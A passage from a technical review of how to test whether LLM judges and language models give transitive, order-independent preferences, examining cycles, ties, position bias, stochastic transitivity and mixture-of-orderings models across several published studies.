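Incomplete data can also hide cycles. If a tester compares a random half of the pairs, only about an eighth of triads have all three verdicts. A leaderboard that compares every system only with one baseline cannot contain a cycle, however inconsistent the judge is, because it never compares the other systems with each other. Testers with incomplete data should search for cycles of every length and report how many triads they could check.

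A tester can also exclude triads even when all three verdicts are available. *LFQA-HP-1M* reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the majority of three judge responses for each comparison of long answers. It gives the case where B beats both A and C as an example of an untestable triad, because those two verdicts do not form a chain that implies a third. But such a triad is transitive whether A or C wins the remaining comparison.

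Leaving out these triads raises the rate. If the same rule excludes triads in which B loses both comparisons, and the labels are arbitrary, the test keeps every circular triad but only a third of the others. Random verdicts would then have a violation rate of 50%, not 25%, and the three reported rates would correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triads. On this reading, GPT-4o violated transitivity even less often than the reported 4.7%, and comparing the reported rates with those from studies that count all triads would be misleading.

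### Triads with ties

When the judge can declare ties, three kinds of triad fail to form a weak order.

| Triad | Example | Is strict preference still transitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | No |
| Mixed | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A tied with C | No |
| Inequality | A tied with B, B tied with C, A ≻ C | Yes |

Cyclic and mixed triads violate transitivity, because a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. In an inequality triad, the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, which is a violation only if the tester requires ties to be transitive as well. A combined count of all three kinds therefore mixes contradictions with cases that reflect the judge's limited ability to tell similar options apart.

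*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines two classes of violation. Its "inequality" class matches the one in the table, but its "circular" class includes mixed triads as well as cycles. In the paper's breakdown for two judges, inequality triads made up 84.6% of the violations by Llama-3.1-8B and 89.9% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. These figures support the statement that 85% to 90% of violations involve ties, but as a minimum, because mixed triads also contain a tie. Strict cycles were at most 15.4% of the violations by the 8B model and 10.1% of those by the 70B model.

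There are so many ties partly because the researchers asked about each pair in both display orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts differed. As described earlier, this rule turns the cycles caused by a first-place bonus into inequality triads. Much of what the study calls non-transitivity may therefore be position bias recorded as ties.

Wang and colleagues' remedy works mainly by breaking these ties. It adds up the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss across the two display orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. If the judge picks A with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, and otherwise picks B, the original method records a tie, while the new one picks A by 1.2 to 0.8. The share of five-answer sets with at least one violation fell from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o.

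Agreement with the labelled verdicts also rose, by 1.2 to 6.9 percentage points for the four main judges. Some of this gain may not reflect better judgment, because a tie always counts as an error when the label names a winner. Even breaking ties at random would improve the score on those pairs.

### Flips and contradictions in SAGE

Feng and colleagues combine flips and contradictions between pairs into one score. Their benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. The score is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a weak order.

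Each flipped pair adds at least 1 to this score, because its two verdicts cannot both agree with the same ranking. The flips alone therefore account for a score of at least 15 times the flip rate.

| Judge and set | Pairs that flip | Score | Minimum from flips | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 7.2% | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 | 0.33 |
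| GPT-5-Chat, easy | 14.3% | 2.16 | 2.15 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5-Chat, hard | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 | 0.16 |
| Human annotators, easy | 14.5% | 2.24 | 2.18 | 0.06 |
| Human annotators, hard | 33.2% | 6.52 | 4.98 | 1.54 |

For both models, flips account for at least 92% of the score, so the score adds little to the results of the swap test. The remainder may understate contradictions between pairs, because a flipped pair carries the same penalty when counted in favour of either option, so it can be counted in whichever direction avoids a cycle.

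The abstract says that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. That figure matches Gemini's flip rate, but GPT-5-Chat flipped on 44% of pairs.

Human annotators flipped less often than GPT-5-Chat on the hard set but had a much larger remainder. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators, so the human figures include disagreement between people and are not evidence that individuals are less consistent.

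### Similar competitors

Xu and colleagues tested transitivity on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that has a judge compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4-Turbo. They tested 20 models from the leaderboard, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges at temperature 0. Each judge compared each pair of answers twice in each display order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities.

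Their first measure is the percentage of instructions for which the verdicts on three models' answers violate transitivity. They compute it twice, first counting any probability other than 1/2 as a preference, then counting probabilities from 0.475 to 0.525 as ties.

Their second measure, the soft deviation, uses the probabilities themselves. For each pair, they use the Bradley–Terry model to predict the probability from the other two pairs. They then compare the prediction with the observed probability using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The soft deviation is the average divergence over the three pairs.

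The table shows the results for three models A, B and C, listed from strongest to weakest on the leaderboard.

| Gap A–B, gap B–C | GPT-4-Turbo: no ties (%) | With ties (%) | Soft deviation | GPT-3.5-Turbo: no ties (%) | With ties (%) | Soft deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 0.25 | 3.98 | 0.112 | 1.12 | 21.37 | 0.265 |
| Large, small | 1.24 | 5.96 | 0.134 | 0.25 | 22.48 | 0.259 |
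| Small, large | 0.99 | 3.98 | 0.122 | 1.86 | 22.86 | 0.263 |
| Small, small | 2.86 | 8.45 | 0.143 | 1.99 | 20.87 | 0.263 |

GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were inconsistent more often when the models it compared were similar. Without ties, it produced cycles on 2 of the 805 instructions when both gaps were large and on 23 when both were small. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no clear pattern.

Most of the violations in the version with ties involve at least one tie. Treating close probabilities as ties cannot create a strict cycle, so the violation rate without ties is an upper limit on the rate of strict cycles with ties. In every row, at least two-thirds of GPT-4-Turbo's violations and at least 90% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's involved ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo's violation rate falls from over 20% to 2% or less when only strict cycles count.

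GPT-3.5-Turbo often strongly favoured the answer in one position. Averaging the two orders then gave a probability close to 1/2, which the researchers counted as a tie. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases determined the remaining small differences. This would explain why strict cycles were so rare, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer, for example, is transitive.

The soft deviation detects differences that a yes-or-no count misses, but it measures how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits, not intransitivity itself. As shown earlier, a judge's probabilities can fail to fit the model even when the judge has a clear order and no cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo's high values therefore do not prove that its preferences were cyclic.

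### Position bias and written reasoning

Violations were much rarer when display order did not affect the verdicts. For the three similar models, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the same answer in both orders on all three pairs for 217 instructions, and one of these had a violation. The other 588 instructions had 67 violations. Averaging the results from both orders, instead of picking one order at random for each comparison, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% across the four sets of models.

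Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is not the only cause of violations, because some remain when the judge is consistent in both orders. For this set of models, the evidence for that claim comes from a single instruction.

Having the judge write out its reasoning reduced position bias but made transitivity worse. The number of instructions on which no verdict changed when the answer order was swapped rose from 217 to 301, while the number with a transitivity violation rose from 68 to 153. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect on transitivity. Across ten models and three tasks, reasoning lowered the share of subsets without a cycle in 29 of 30 cases and left it unchanged in the other. Mistral-7B's share on summaries fell from 95.1% to 64.7%.

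Both groups suggest that reasoning leads a judge to apply different standards to different comparisons. It might focus on accuracy when it compares A with B and on clarity when it compares B with C. If so, fixing the standards in advance should help. Xu and colleagues gave the judge a checklist for each instruction, and violations fell only slightly, from 68 to 64. Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, which reduced flips by 16.1% and their combined score by 11.0%.

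Feng and colleagues also found that more reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more consistent, but their score mostly measures flips, which reasoning also reduced for GPT-4-Turbo. Their finding therefore may not conflict with the other results. To find out whether reasoning helps, testers should report flips and cycles separately.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

A leaderboard averages verdicts over many instructions, which can remove the cycles found on individual instructions. Xu and colleagues computed win rates for all 190 pairs of the 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and found no cycles. When they used one randomly chosen order and a single call for each comparison, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

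Even without cycles, the ranking depended on the baseline. The researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of models had the same position in all of them, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average.

Changing the baseline opponent can change the order of two systems even when there is no cycle, because different opponents expose different strengths. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their direct comparisons. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of the time and GPT-4o won 68%, so GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher with Claude as the baseline. GPT-4o ranks higher with Llama-3-70B as the baseline. Testers therefore cannot rule out baseline effects just by finding no cycles among the systems.

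To avoid this dependence, Xu and colleagues fit Bradley–Terry scores to the full round robin. They compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes.

| Method | Kendall's τ with Chatbot Arena | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0.632 | 35 |
| Round robin | 0.684 | 30 |
| Fixed baseline, corrected for length | 0.821 | 17 |
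| Round robin, corrected for length | 0.863 | 13 |

The last column converts τ into a number of model pairs, assuming no ties. On this set of models, the round robin corrected only four or five pairs, while adjusting for the judge's preference for long answers corrected 17 or 18. A developer with a limited budget would therefore benefit more from the length correction.

A full round robin of 20 models requires 190 comparisons between models, each covering all 805 instructions, whereas comparing every model with a fixed baseline requires 19. To reduce the number of comparisons, Xu and colleagues add models one at a time. Each new model first faces a random opponent, then the models whose current Bradley–Terry scores are closest to its own. This method requires 65 comparisons, and its agreement with Chatbot Arena was nearly the same as that of the full round robin.

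The method with fewer comparisons is better suited to producing a ranking than to testing the judge. It leaves out 125 of the 190 pairs, which means many triads are missing at least one comparison. It also chooses closely matched opponents, where violations are most common, so the remaining triads are not representative.

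## Whether repeated answers come from one ranking or several

When a judge compares each pair once in a round robin, its answers can form a cycle by chance. Suppose a judge picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 65% of the time. Its most common answers follow the order A, B, C. But in a single round, the probability of a cycle is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.126 in one direction and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.104 in the other. The total is 23%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. With probabilities of 90%, 90% and 95%, a cycle would still appear in 5% of rounds.

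Researchers can estimate a judge's choice probabilities by repeating the questions. To test these for transitivity, they need conditions for probabilities rather than single verdicts. Some conditions assume the judge has one ranking and makes errors. Others allow it to have several rankings and follow a different one each time.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if p(a,b) and p(b,c) are at least 1/2, then p(a,c) is also at least 1/2. It rules out cycles in the majority verdicts but does not constrain the size of the majorities.

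Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(a,c) to be at least as large as both p(a,b) and p(b,c). The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies it, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. Any other model also satisfies it if each option has one score and the choice probability depends only on the score gap and rises with it.

A judge with a sensible, stable order can violate the strong condition. Suppose A and B are the same essay, except that A corrects a spelling mistake, and C is a different essay of similar quality. The judge might pick A over B 99% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 62% of the time. There is no cycle, but the strong condition would require at least 99% for A over C. A and B are easy to compare because they are otherwise identical, even though their quality barely differs. These probabilities do satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity,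 which only requires the probability of picking A over C to be at least the smaller of the other two, here 60%. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how worms choose between odours, defines the moderate condition this way.

### A mixture of orderings

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates the case of several rankings with a student who repeatedly offers an adviser a choice of two meeting places. The adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time, so the majority choices form a cycle.

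The adviser has always chosen the nearest place, but teaches in a different building on each of three days. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Each order is transitive, but together they produce the Condorcet paradox described earlier, with days in place of judging criteria.

In a mixture of orderings, each answer follows a strict total order drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The choice probability p(a,b) is then the total probability of the orders that put a above b. This limits the possible choice probabilities. Every order that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, and the share of orders that do both is at least p(a,b) + p(b,c) − 1. So p(a,c) cannot be smaller than that, which gives the triangle inequality

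p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) ≤ 1.

The adviser's probabilities give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues compare this adviser with a second, who picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 70% of the time. The second adviser's sum is 1.1, which exceeds the limit even though the choices look more consistent. No set of teaching locations could produce them, because the adviser would have to be closer to A than to C at least 80% of the time.

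Weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model are independent, as the first two rows of the table show.

| p(a,b), p(b,c), p(a,c) | Weak | Strong | Triangle sum | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1/2 | Pass | Fail | 1.5 | Fail |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | Fail | Fail | 0.8 | Pass |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | Pass | Fail | 1.1 | Fail |
| 0.99, 0.6, 0.62 | Pass | Fail | 0.97 | Pass |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | Pass | Pass | 0.6 | Pass |

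For up to five options, a set of forced-choice probabilities can come from a mixture of orderings if and only if every triple satisfies the triangle inequality, however its three options are labelled. Strong stochastic transitivity implies these inequalities, so it also implies the mixture model for up to five options. With six or more options, the triangle inequalities are necessary but not sufficient, and a tester has to check further conditions or search for a suitable mixture.

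Passing the mixture test is weak evidence of coherent preferences when the choice probabilities are close to 1/2. A judge that tosses a coin for every verdict passes because its probabilities are all 1/2, the same as those of a judge that ranks the options A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half.

### The dispute over human intransitivity

The best-known evidence for intransitive human preferences comes from a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. A person might choose the larger prize when the chances of winning are close, and the better chance otherwise. This rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, can produce a cycle, as can the earlier rule of picking the clearer answer when accuracy is nearly tied. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept eight who seemed prone to such choices,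 and asked each about every pair 20 times.

Tversky concluded that some of the eight people violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985, the psychologists Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that his significance test was wrong for this kind of hypothesis, and that only one violation was significant under a correct test. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the same data against the mixture model. Six of the eight people had choice proportions outside the model's limits, but only one person's were clearly too far outside for sampling error to explain.

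They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, updated cash prizes and two new sets of gambles. Two of the 54 sets of answers, both from the same student, significantly violated the mixture model. A test at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms in 54 tests. *Risky decision making*, a later paper on transitivity, reports that two other attempts also failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

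The replication also shows why the number of cycles is a poor guide to whether a mixture model fits. One student produced 49 circular triads out of 200, about as many as guessing would, but met every condition of the model. Choice probabilities near 1/2 can produce many cycles without violating it. The student who violated the model did so on one set of gambles, where they produced only 29 circular triads. Even a few cycles can come from firm preferences that no mixture allows.

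### Llama models choosing between gambles

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, an early test on language models, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) used Tversky's gambles. They tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of five gambles, written in six formats. With ten random seeds and both display orders, this produced 60,000 choices.

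For each AI model, gamble set and format, the researchers calculated two Bayes factors, one for weak stochastic transitivity and one for the mixture model. Each factor measured how well that account predicted the data compared with a baseline that allowed any choice probabilities. They counted a violation when the factor was below 0.316, meaning the baseline predicted the data more than about three times as well. Only 11 of the 600 factors were that low, ten for the mixture model and one for weak transitivity. All 11 came from AI models tuned for chat or instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

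These results do not show that the models had stable preferences. The researchers combined both display orders, so a model that always picked "Gamble 1" would choose each gamble in exactly half of its 20 answers. Its choice probabilities would all appear to be 1/2, well within what the mixture model allows. Song and colleagues note that the mixture model allows only about 5% of the possible sets of choice probabilities for five options. If all sets are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor for the mixture model can therefore reach about 20, and a model that always picks "Gamble 1" would come close to that. Its Bayes factor for weak transitivity would be about 1, which is inconclusive. Results from the base models, which had no chat or instruction tuning, consistently favoured the mixture model over weak transitivity, as position bias would predict.

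A year later, the same researchers reached a more negative conclusion in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026). They tested the same ten models and ten others on the same gambles, but read the choice probabilities from the first token of the answer. On average, instruction-tuned models satisfied weak transitivity in 24.4 of 30 combinations of gamble set and format, and base models in 19.9, while random verdicts would satisfy it in 3.5.

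The change in method explains at least part of the difference. The 2025 study counted a violation only when the evidence against transitivity was substantial. The 2026 study counted one whenever any of ten triads missed the condition by any amount. A probability of 0.499 where the condition requires 0.5 would count as a violation in the 2026 study but have no noticeable effect in the 2025 study.

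Raising the temperature also made the models fit the mixture model more often, in an average of 28.1 of 30 cases at temperature 2, compared with 25.2 at temperature 0.2. The researchers attribute this to arithmetic, because a higher temperature moves every probability towards 1/2. For the second adviser, doubling the temperature halves the log-odds, which turns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 into 0.75, 0.75 and 0.60. The triangle sum falls from 1.1 to 0.9, so the judge now passes, although the ranking of the underlying scores is unchanged. Weak transitivity barely depends on temperature, because halving the log-odds never moves a probability across 1/2.

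Of 6,000 triads, 222 formed a cycle in the direction Tversky's rule predicts, and 108 formed one in the opposite direction. Noise around equal preferences should produce both directions about equally often, so the cycles were not purely random. Qwen 3 30B alone accounted for 54 of the 222, but 14 of the 20 models had more cycles in the predicted direction than in the opposite one.

### Rankings of moral violations

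*Do large language models rank moral values?* applies these tests to moral judgments by five newer models, all with reasoning switched off. The options were one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one set, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats and a woman sprays graffiti on a courthouse. The model had to say which of two situations was morally worse, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave to each answer.

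The study used six sets of seven descriptions, arranged from the most to the least severe, with two display orders for each. This gives 12 choice sets per model and 60 in total, each with 21 choice probabilities. A set fits one order weakly if it meets the study's lenient standard of 50% agreement on every pair, and firmly if it meets the strict standard of 90%. With seven options, the triangle inequalities do not settle whether a mixture of orders fits, so the researchers listed all 7! = 5,040 orders and used linear programming to look for weights that reproduced the 21 probabilities.

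| Model | Fits one order weakly, out of 12 | Fits one order firmly | Fits a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Of the 60 sets, 36 fit one order, whereas random verdicts would produce an expected 0.14. Twenty-one forced verdicts can form 2²¹ = 2,097,152 patterns, of which 5,040 are strict total orders, so random verdicts would fit an order 0.24% of the time.

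Answers can fit a ranking that does not reflect the content of the options, because each set of answers used only one display order. Llama 4 ranked the fifth set of situations transitively in both display orders, and both rankings count among the 36, but one is almost the exact reverse of the other. On 20 of the 21 pairs, the model favoured the same position both times, so its verdicts are almost no evidence of which situation it treats as worse.

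Across all models, reversing the display order changed the ranking, or the triads that violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. Some changes were small, such as GPT-5.2 swapping two neighbouring principles in the first set. In 8 of the 30 cases, the reversal changed whether the set fitted any single ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, giving the same result in both display orders for three of its six sets.

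Differences between the six sets are less of a problem, because each set presents each principle through a different situation. A judge can reasonably treat hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler as less serious than killing cats. The results therefore rank particular situations, and any ranking of the principles has to be inferred from them.

A judge with firm preferences can still fail the mixture test. If it picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time, but A over C only 91% of the time, its triangle sum is 1.07, which exceeds the limit of 1. GPT-5.2 gave the same firm ranking of the fourth set in both display orders, yet one of the two sets of probabilities failed the test. A pass-or-fail result does not distinguish such a near miss from a large violation. The test allowed for small numerical errors, but the paper does not give the value of the tolerance, ε.

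### How averaging can create a ranking

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets of probabilities, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single order and a mixture of orders. All four averages ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad, which resembles the usual human ranking. Gemini's average fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 individual sets did.

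For example, suppose p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(a,c) are 1, 1 and 0 in one display order, and 0, 0 and 1 in the other. Each order produces a perfect cycle and fails both tests, but averaging the two orders gives 1/2 for every pair, which passes both.

Averaging sets that each fit a mixture always gives a set that fits a mixture, because their distributions of orders can be combined. But averaging sets that satisfy weak transitivity can give a set that violates it. *Do large language models rank moral values?* gives the example of (0.9, 0.6, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.9, 0), which each fit one order but whose average, (0.55, 0.75, 0.45), contains a cycle.

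The abstract's conclusion that averaging produced structure "that matched no individual choice set" is true of the rankings for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to the one it gave for the fourth set, in both display orders.

Averaging the two display orders corrects for position bias, so a ranking that appears only after this step may be the judge's real preference. Averaging over the six severity levels is harder to justify because it combines judgments about different situations. The study did both at once, so it does not show how much of the new structure came from removing position bias. Because the researchers published all 60 sets of probabilities, others could average the two display orders within each severity level and test the resulting 30 sets without querying the models again.

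### Mixtures that predict better than one score

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that cycles arise because a model's answers combine several coherent rankings. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 options in each of four tasks: the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one of two people. The models compared each pair repeatedly, with four versions of the prompt and with the options shown in both orders.

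The researchers first tested whether one score for each option, plus independent random noise, could explain the answers. Such a model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so they measured how far p(a,c) fell below the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c), on average over all triples. The second adviser's probabilities, for example, have a shortfall of 0.2. Random sampling produces some shortfall even if the model is correct. To estimate how much, they ranked the options by average win rate, fitted a rising curve that predicts each choice probability from the difference in win rates, and simulated answers from the curve 1,000 times.

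The observed shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all cases. GPT-OSS 20B's violations included a clear majority cycle. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

When the researchers repeated the test separately for each prompt and display order, the median excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. An excess of 0.0002 can be statistically significant but makes no practical difference to a ranking.

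Testing each display order separately also does not remove position bias, although Chawla and colleagues intend it to, because a first-place bonus can create cycles within one order, as shown earlier. Their main test pools both orders, which handles a constant bonus better, but it also pools the four prompts, and the model might rank the options differently under different prompts. Averaging both orders within one prompt would address both problems. The simulated baseline is approximate, since its derivation assumes that the options' scores are fairly close together.

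A judge can fail the single-score model and still have a single ranking. The essay judge at the start of this section, for example, has one order and no cycles but fails strong transitivity. Rejecting the single-score model is therefore compatible with the 36 moral choice sets that fit one order weakly.

To test their own explanation, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models:

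p(a,b) = Σ wₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)pₖ(a,b)].

Here wₖ is the weight of component k, pₖ is its Bradley–Terry probability, and αₖ is the share of its answers that are coin tosses. The researchers hid all answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this for each fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin tosses. The largest gains were on the half-lives and the car dilemmas.

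The effective number of components, which is 1 when one component has all the weight and 5 when five share it equally, also varied. It was 1.00 in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task. One of these was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, even though its excess shortfall of 0.077 was among the larger ones. In such cases the answers violate strong transitivity, but the fitted mixture does not explain why.

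High estimates are also uncertain. In simulations, the method recovered up to four components well but was less reliable with five, and two of the reported estimates are close to 4.9. Four of the 28 estimates came from fits that did not converge properly.

A model's answers can come from several rankings even if it doesn't have several sets of values. When ranking cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the main component. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, since the model seems to switch between wrong beliefs about the same city. They interpret the components in the car dilemmas as different ethical views, but the prediction test would give the same kind of result whether the components reflected ethical views or confusion.

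### Why the two studies disagree

*Do large language models rank moral values?* finds little evidence for mixtures of orderings, while Chawla and colleagues argue that mixtures explain model preferences better than a single score. Part of the conflict comes from different uses of the term "random utility". Chawla and colleagues use it for models with one score per option and independent noise, while the paper on moral values uses it for any random assignment of utilities to options, including those with correlated noise. Each random draw puts the options in some order, so this broader model is the same as a mixture of orderings.

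The broader definition includes the single-score models. It also includes the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fit, because each Bradley–Terry component, and each coin toss, is equivalent to drawing an order at random. Choice probabilities that fail the moral study's mixture test therefore cannot come from Chawla and colleagues' model, however many components it has. The two studies' conclusions about whether such mixtures describe language models conflict, even after allowing for their different terminology.

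The two studies define success differently, though. Chawla and colleagues test whether a mixture predicts better than a single score, which it can do even if it fits imperfectly. The moral study tests whether a mixture reproduces all 21 probabilities almost exactly, so a set of answers could pass the first test but fail this one.

The source of the probabilities also matters. The moral study took each set from one prompt in one display order, where position bias can cause a failure. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to sampled answers pooled over eight combinations of prompt and order. The moral study's averages suggest that pooling makes a mixture more likely to fit. Some components may even correspond to different prompts, in which case the model would have one ranking for each wording rather than several competing under the same wording.

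The studies had no models in common. Several of Chawla and colleagues' models reasoned before answering, while none in the moral study did. The moral study compared seven options at a time and Chawla and colleagues compared 50, and a mixture of rankings has to satisfy many more conditions when there are more options.

An experiment could settle the disagreement by giving the same models the same options, with and without reasoning. It would average both display orders within a single prompt, then measure the distance to the nearest mixture of orderings instead of only recording a pass or fail. For three options with a triangle sum of 1.07, changing each probability by 0.023 is enough to reach a mixture. With probabilities of 1, 1 and 1/2, each would have to change by 0.167. Comparing these distances with the variation between prompts that have the same meaning would show whether the failures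 are large enough to matter.

Even a perfect fit would not prove that the judge has several rankings, because choice probabilities for separate pairs do not show which verdicts occur together. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) contrasts two assumptions. One is that people draw a new order for every choice, and the other is that they keep one true set of preferences throughout a block of questions and make random errors. The adviser's choice probabilities would be the same whether the adviser answered all three questions on one day or answered each on a separately and randomly chosen day. The answers would never form a cycle in the first case, but would form one a third of the time in the second, since (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3.

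Researchers can look for this difference by asking a model about several pairs in one conversation. In a 2026 study, Song and colleagues came close to this by showing 12 models a record of their ten most recent choices before each new question. If this record had helped a model settle on one ranking, its answers should have become more consistent. Instead, the average number of cases that satisfied weak transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and the number that fitted a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7. The results also depended on the order of the questions. Across ten question orders, the number of cases in which Llama 2 13B fitted a mixture ranged from none to all 30.

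## Experiments that add or remove options

To find out whether a third option changes a judge's choice between two others, a tester has to ask about the same two options in different sets, because comparing pairs alone cannot show this. "Independence from irrelevant alternatives" refers to at least four conditions on the judge's answers, and a judge can satisfy one while violating another.

### Four conditions with one name

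| Condition | What the tester changes | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's condition | How group members rank other options | The group's ranking of A and B |
| Contraction consistency (Sen's α) | The option set | The pick, if it is still available |
| Luce's constant ratio | The option set | The probability of picking A divided by that of picking B |
| Preserved order | The option set | Whether A ranks above B |

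The economist Kenneth Arrow's independence condition requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. Suppose five judges rank three answers, and a developer awards two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three judges rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C, so A wins by 8 points to 7. If those two judges change their ranking to B, C, A, then B wins by 7 points to 6, although no judge has changed its order of A and B. The points system causes this reversal, even if each judge is perfectly consistent. Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule that always produces a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and meets this condition must follow a single member's preferences.

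The other three conditions apply to a single judge. Contraction consistency and preserved order concern definite answers, while the constant-ratio condition, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, concerns probabilities. If the ratio between two options' probabilities stays constant, the more probable option stays more probable, but the order can also stay the same when the ratio changes. For example, a judge might pick A over B 60% of the time, then pick A 50%, B 45% and C 5% of the time when C is added. A is still ahead of B, but the ratio has fallen from 1.5 to about 1.1.

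Adding option C can reverse a single answer even if the ratio of A choices to B choices stays constant. If the judge never picks C, and picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time whether or not C is offered, one answer without C and one with C will disagree 48% of the time.

Researchers usually measure changes in the ratio on a logarithmic scale, in nats. An increase of 0.69 nats doubles the odds of A against B, and an increase of 1 nat multiplies them by 2.72. In the example above, the odds fall by 0.3 nats.

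### Stable order, unstable odds

When a third option is added, language models often keep the original two in the same order but change the odds of choosing one over the other. Buchanan and Foster (2026) found this in twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Each model chose between two investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either.

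Buchanan and Foster scored each comparison as 2/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the change in log-odds, so a score of 1 means the odds did not change. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the odds changed equally in every comparison, these averages would correspond to a change by a factor of about 15 for Gemma and 1.2 for Llama. They report that the order of the two original portfolios was relatively stable and that the changes in odds affected choices only when a model was nearly indifferent.

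Gemma's score is low partly because its probabilities are extreme. Buchanan and Foster also estimated how strongly each model's log-odds respond to a difference in value. The response was strongest for Gemma 4, which had the lowest score, and weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest. When they trained three copies of Llama to have the same preferences but different response strengths, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and then to 0.50 with each doubling of the strength. A low score can therefore come from strong preferences as well as from sensitivity to the option set.

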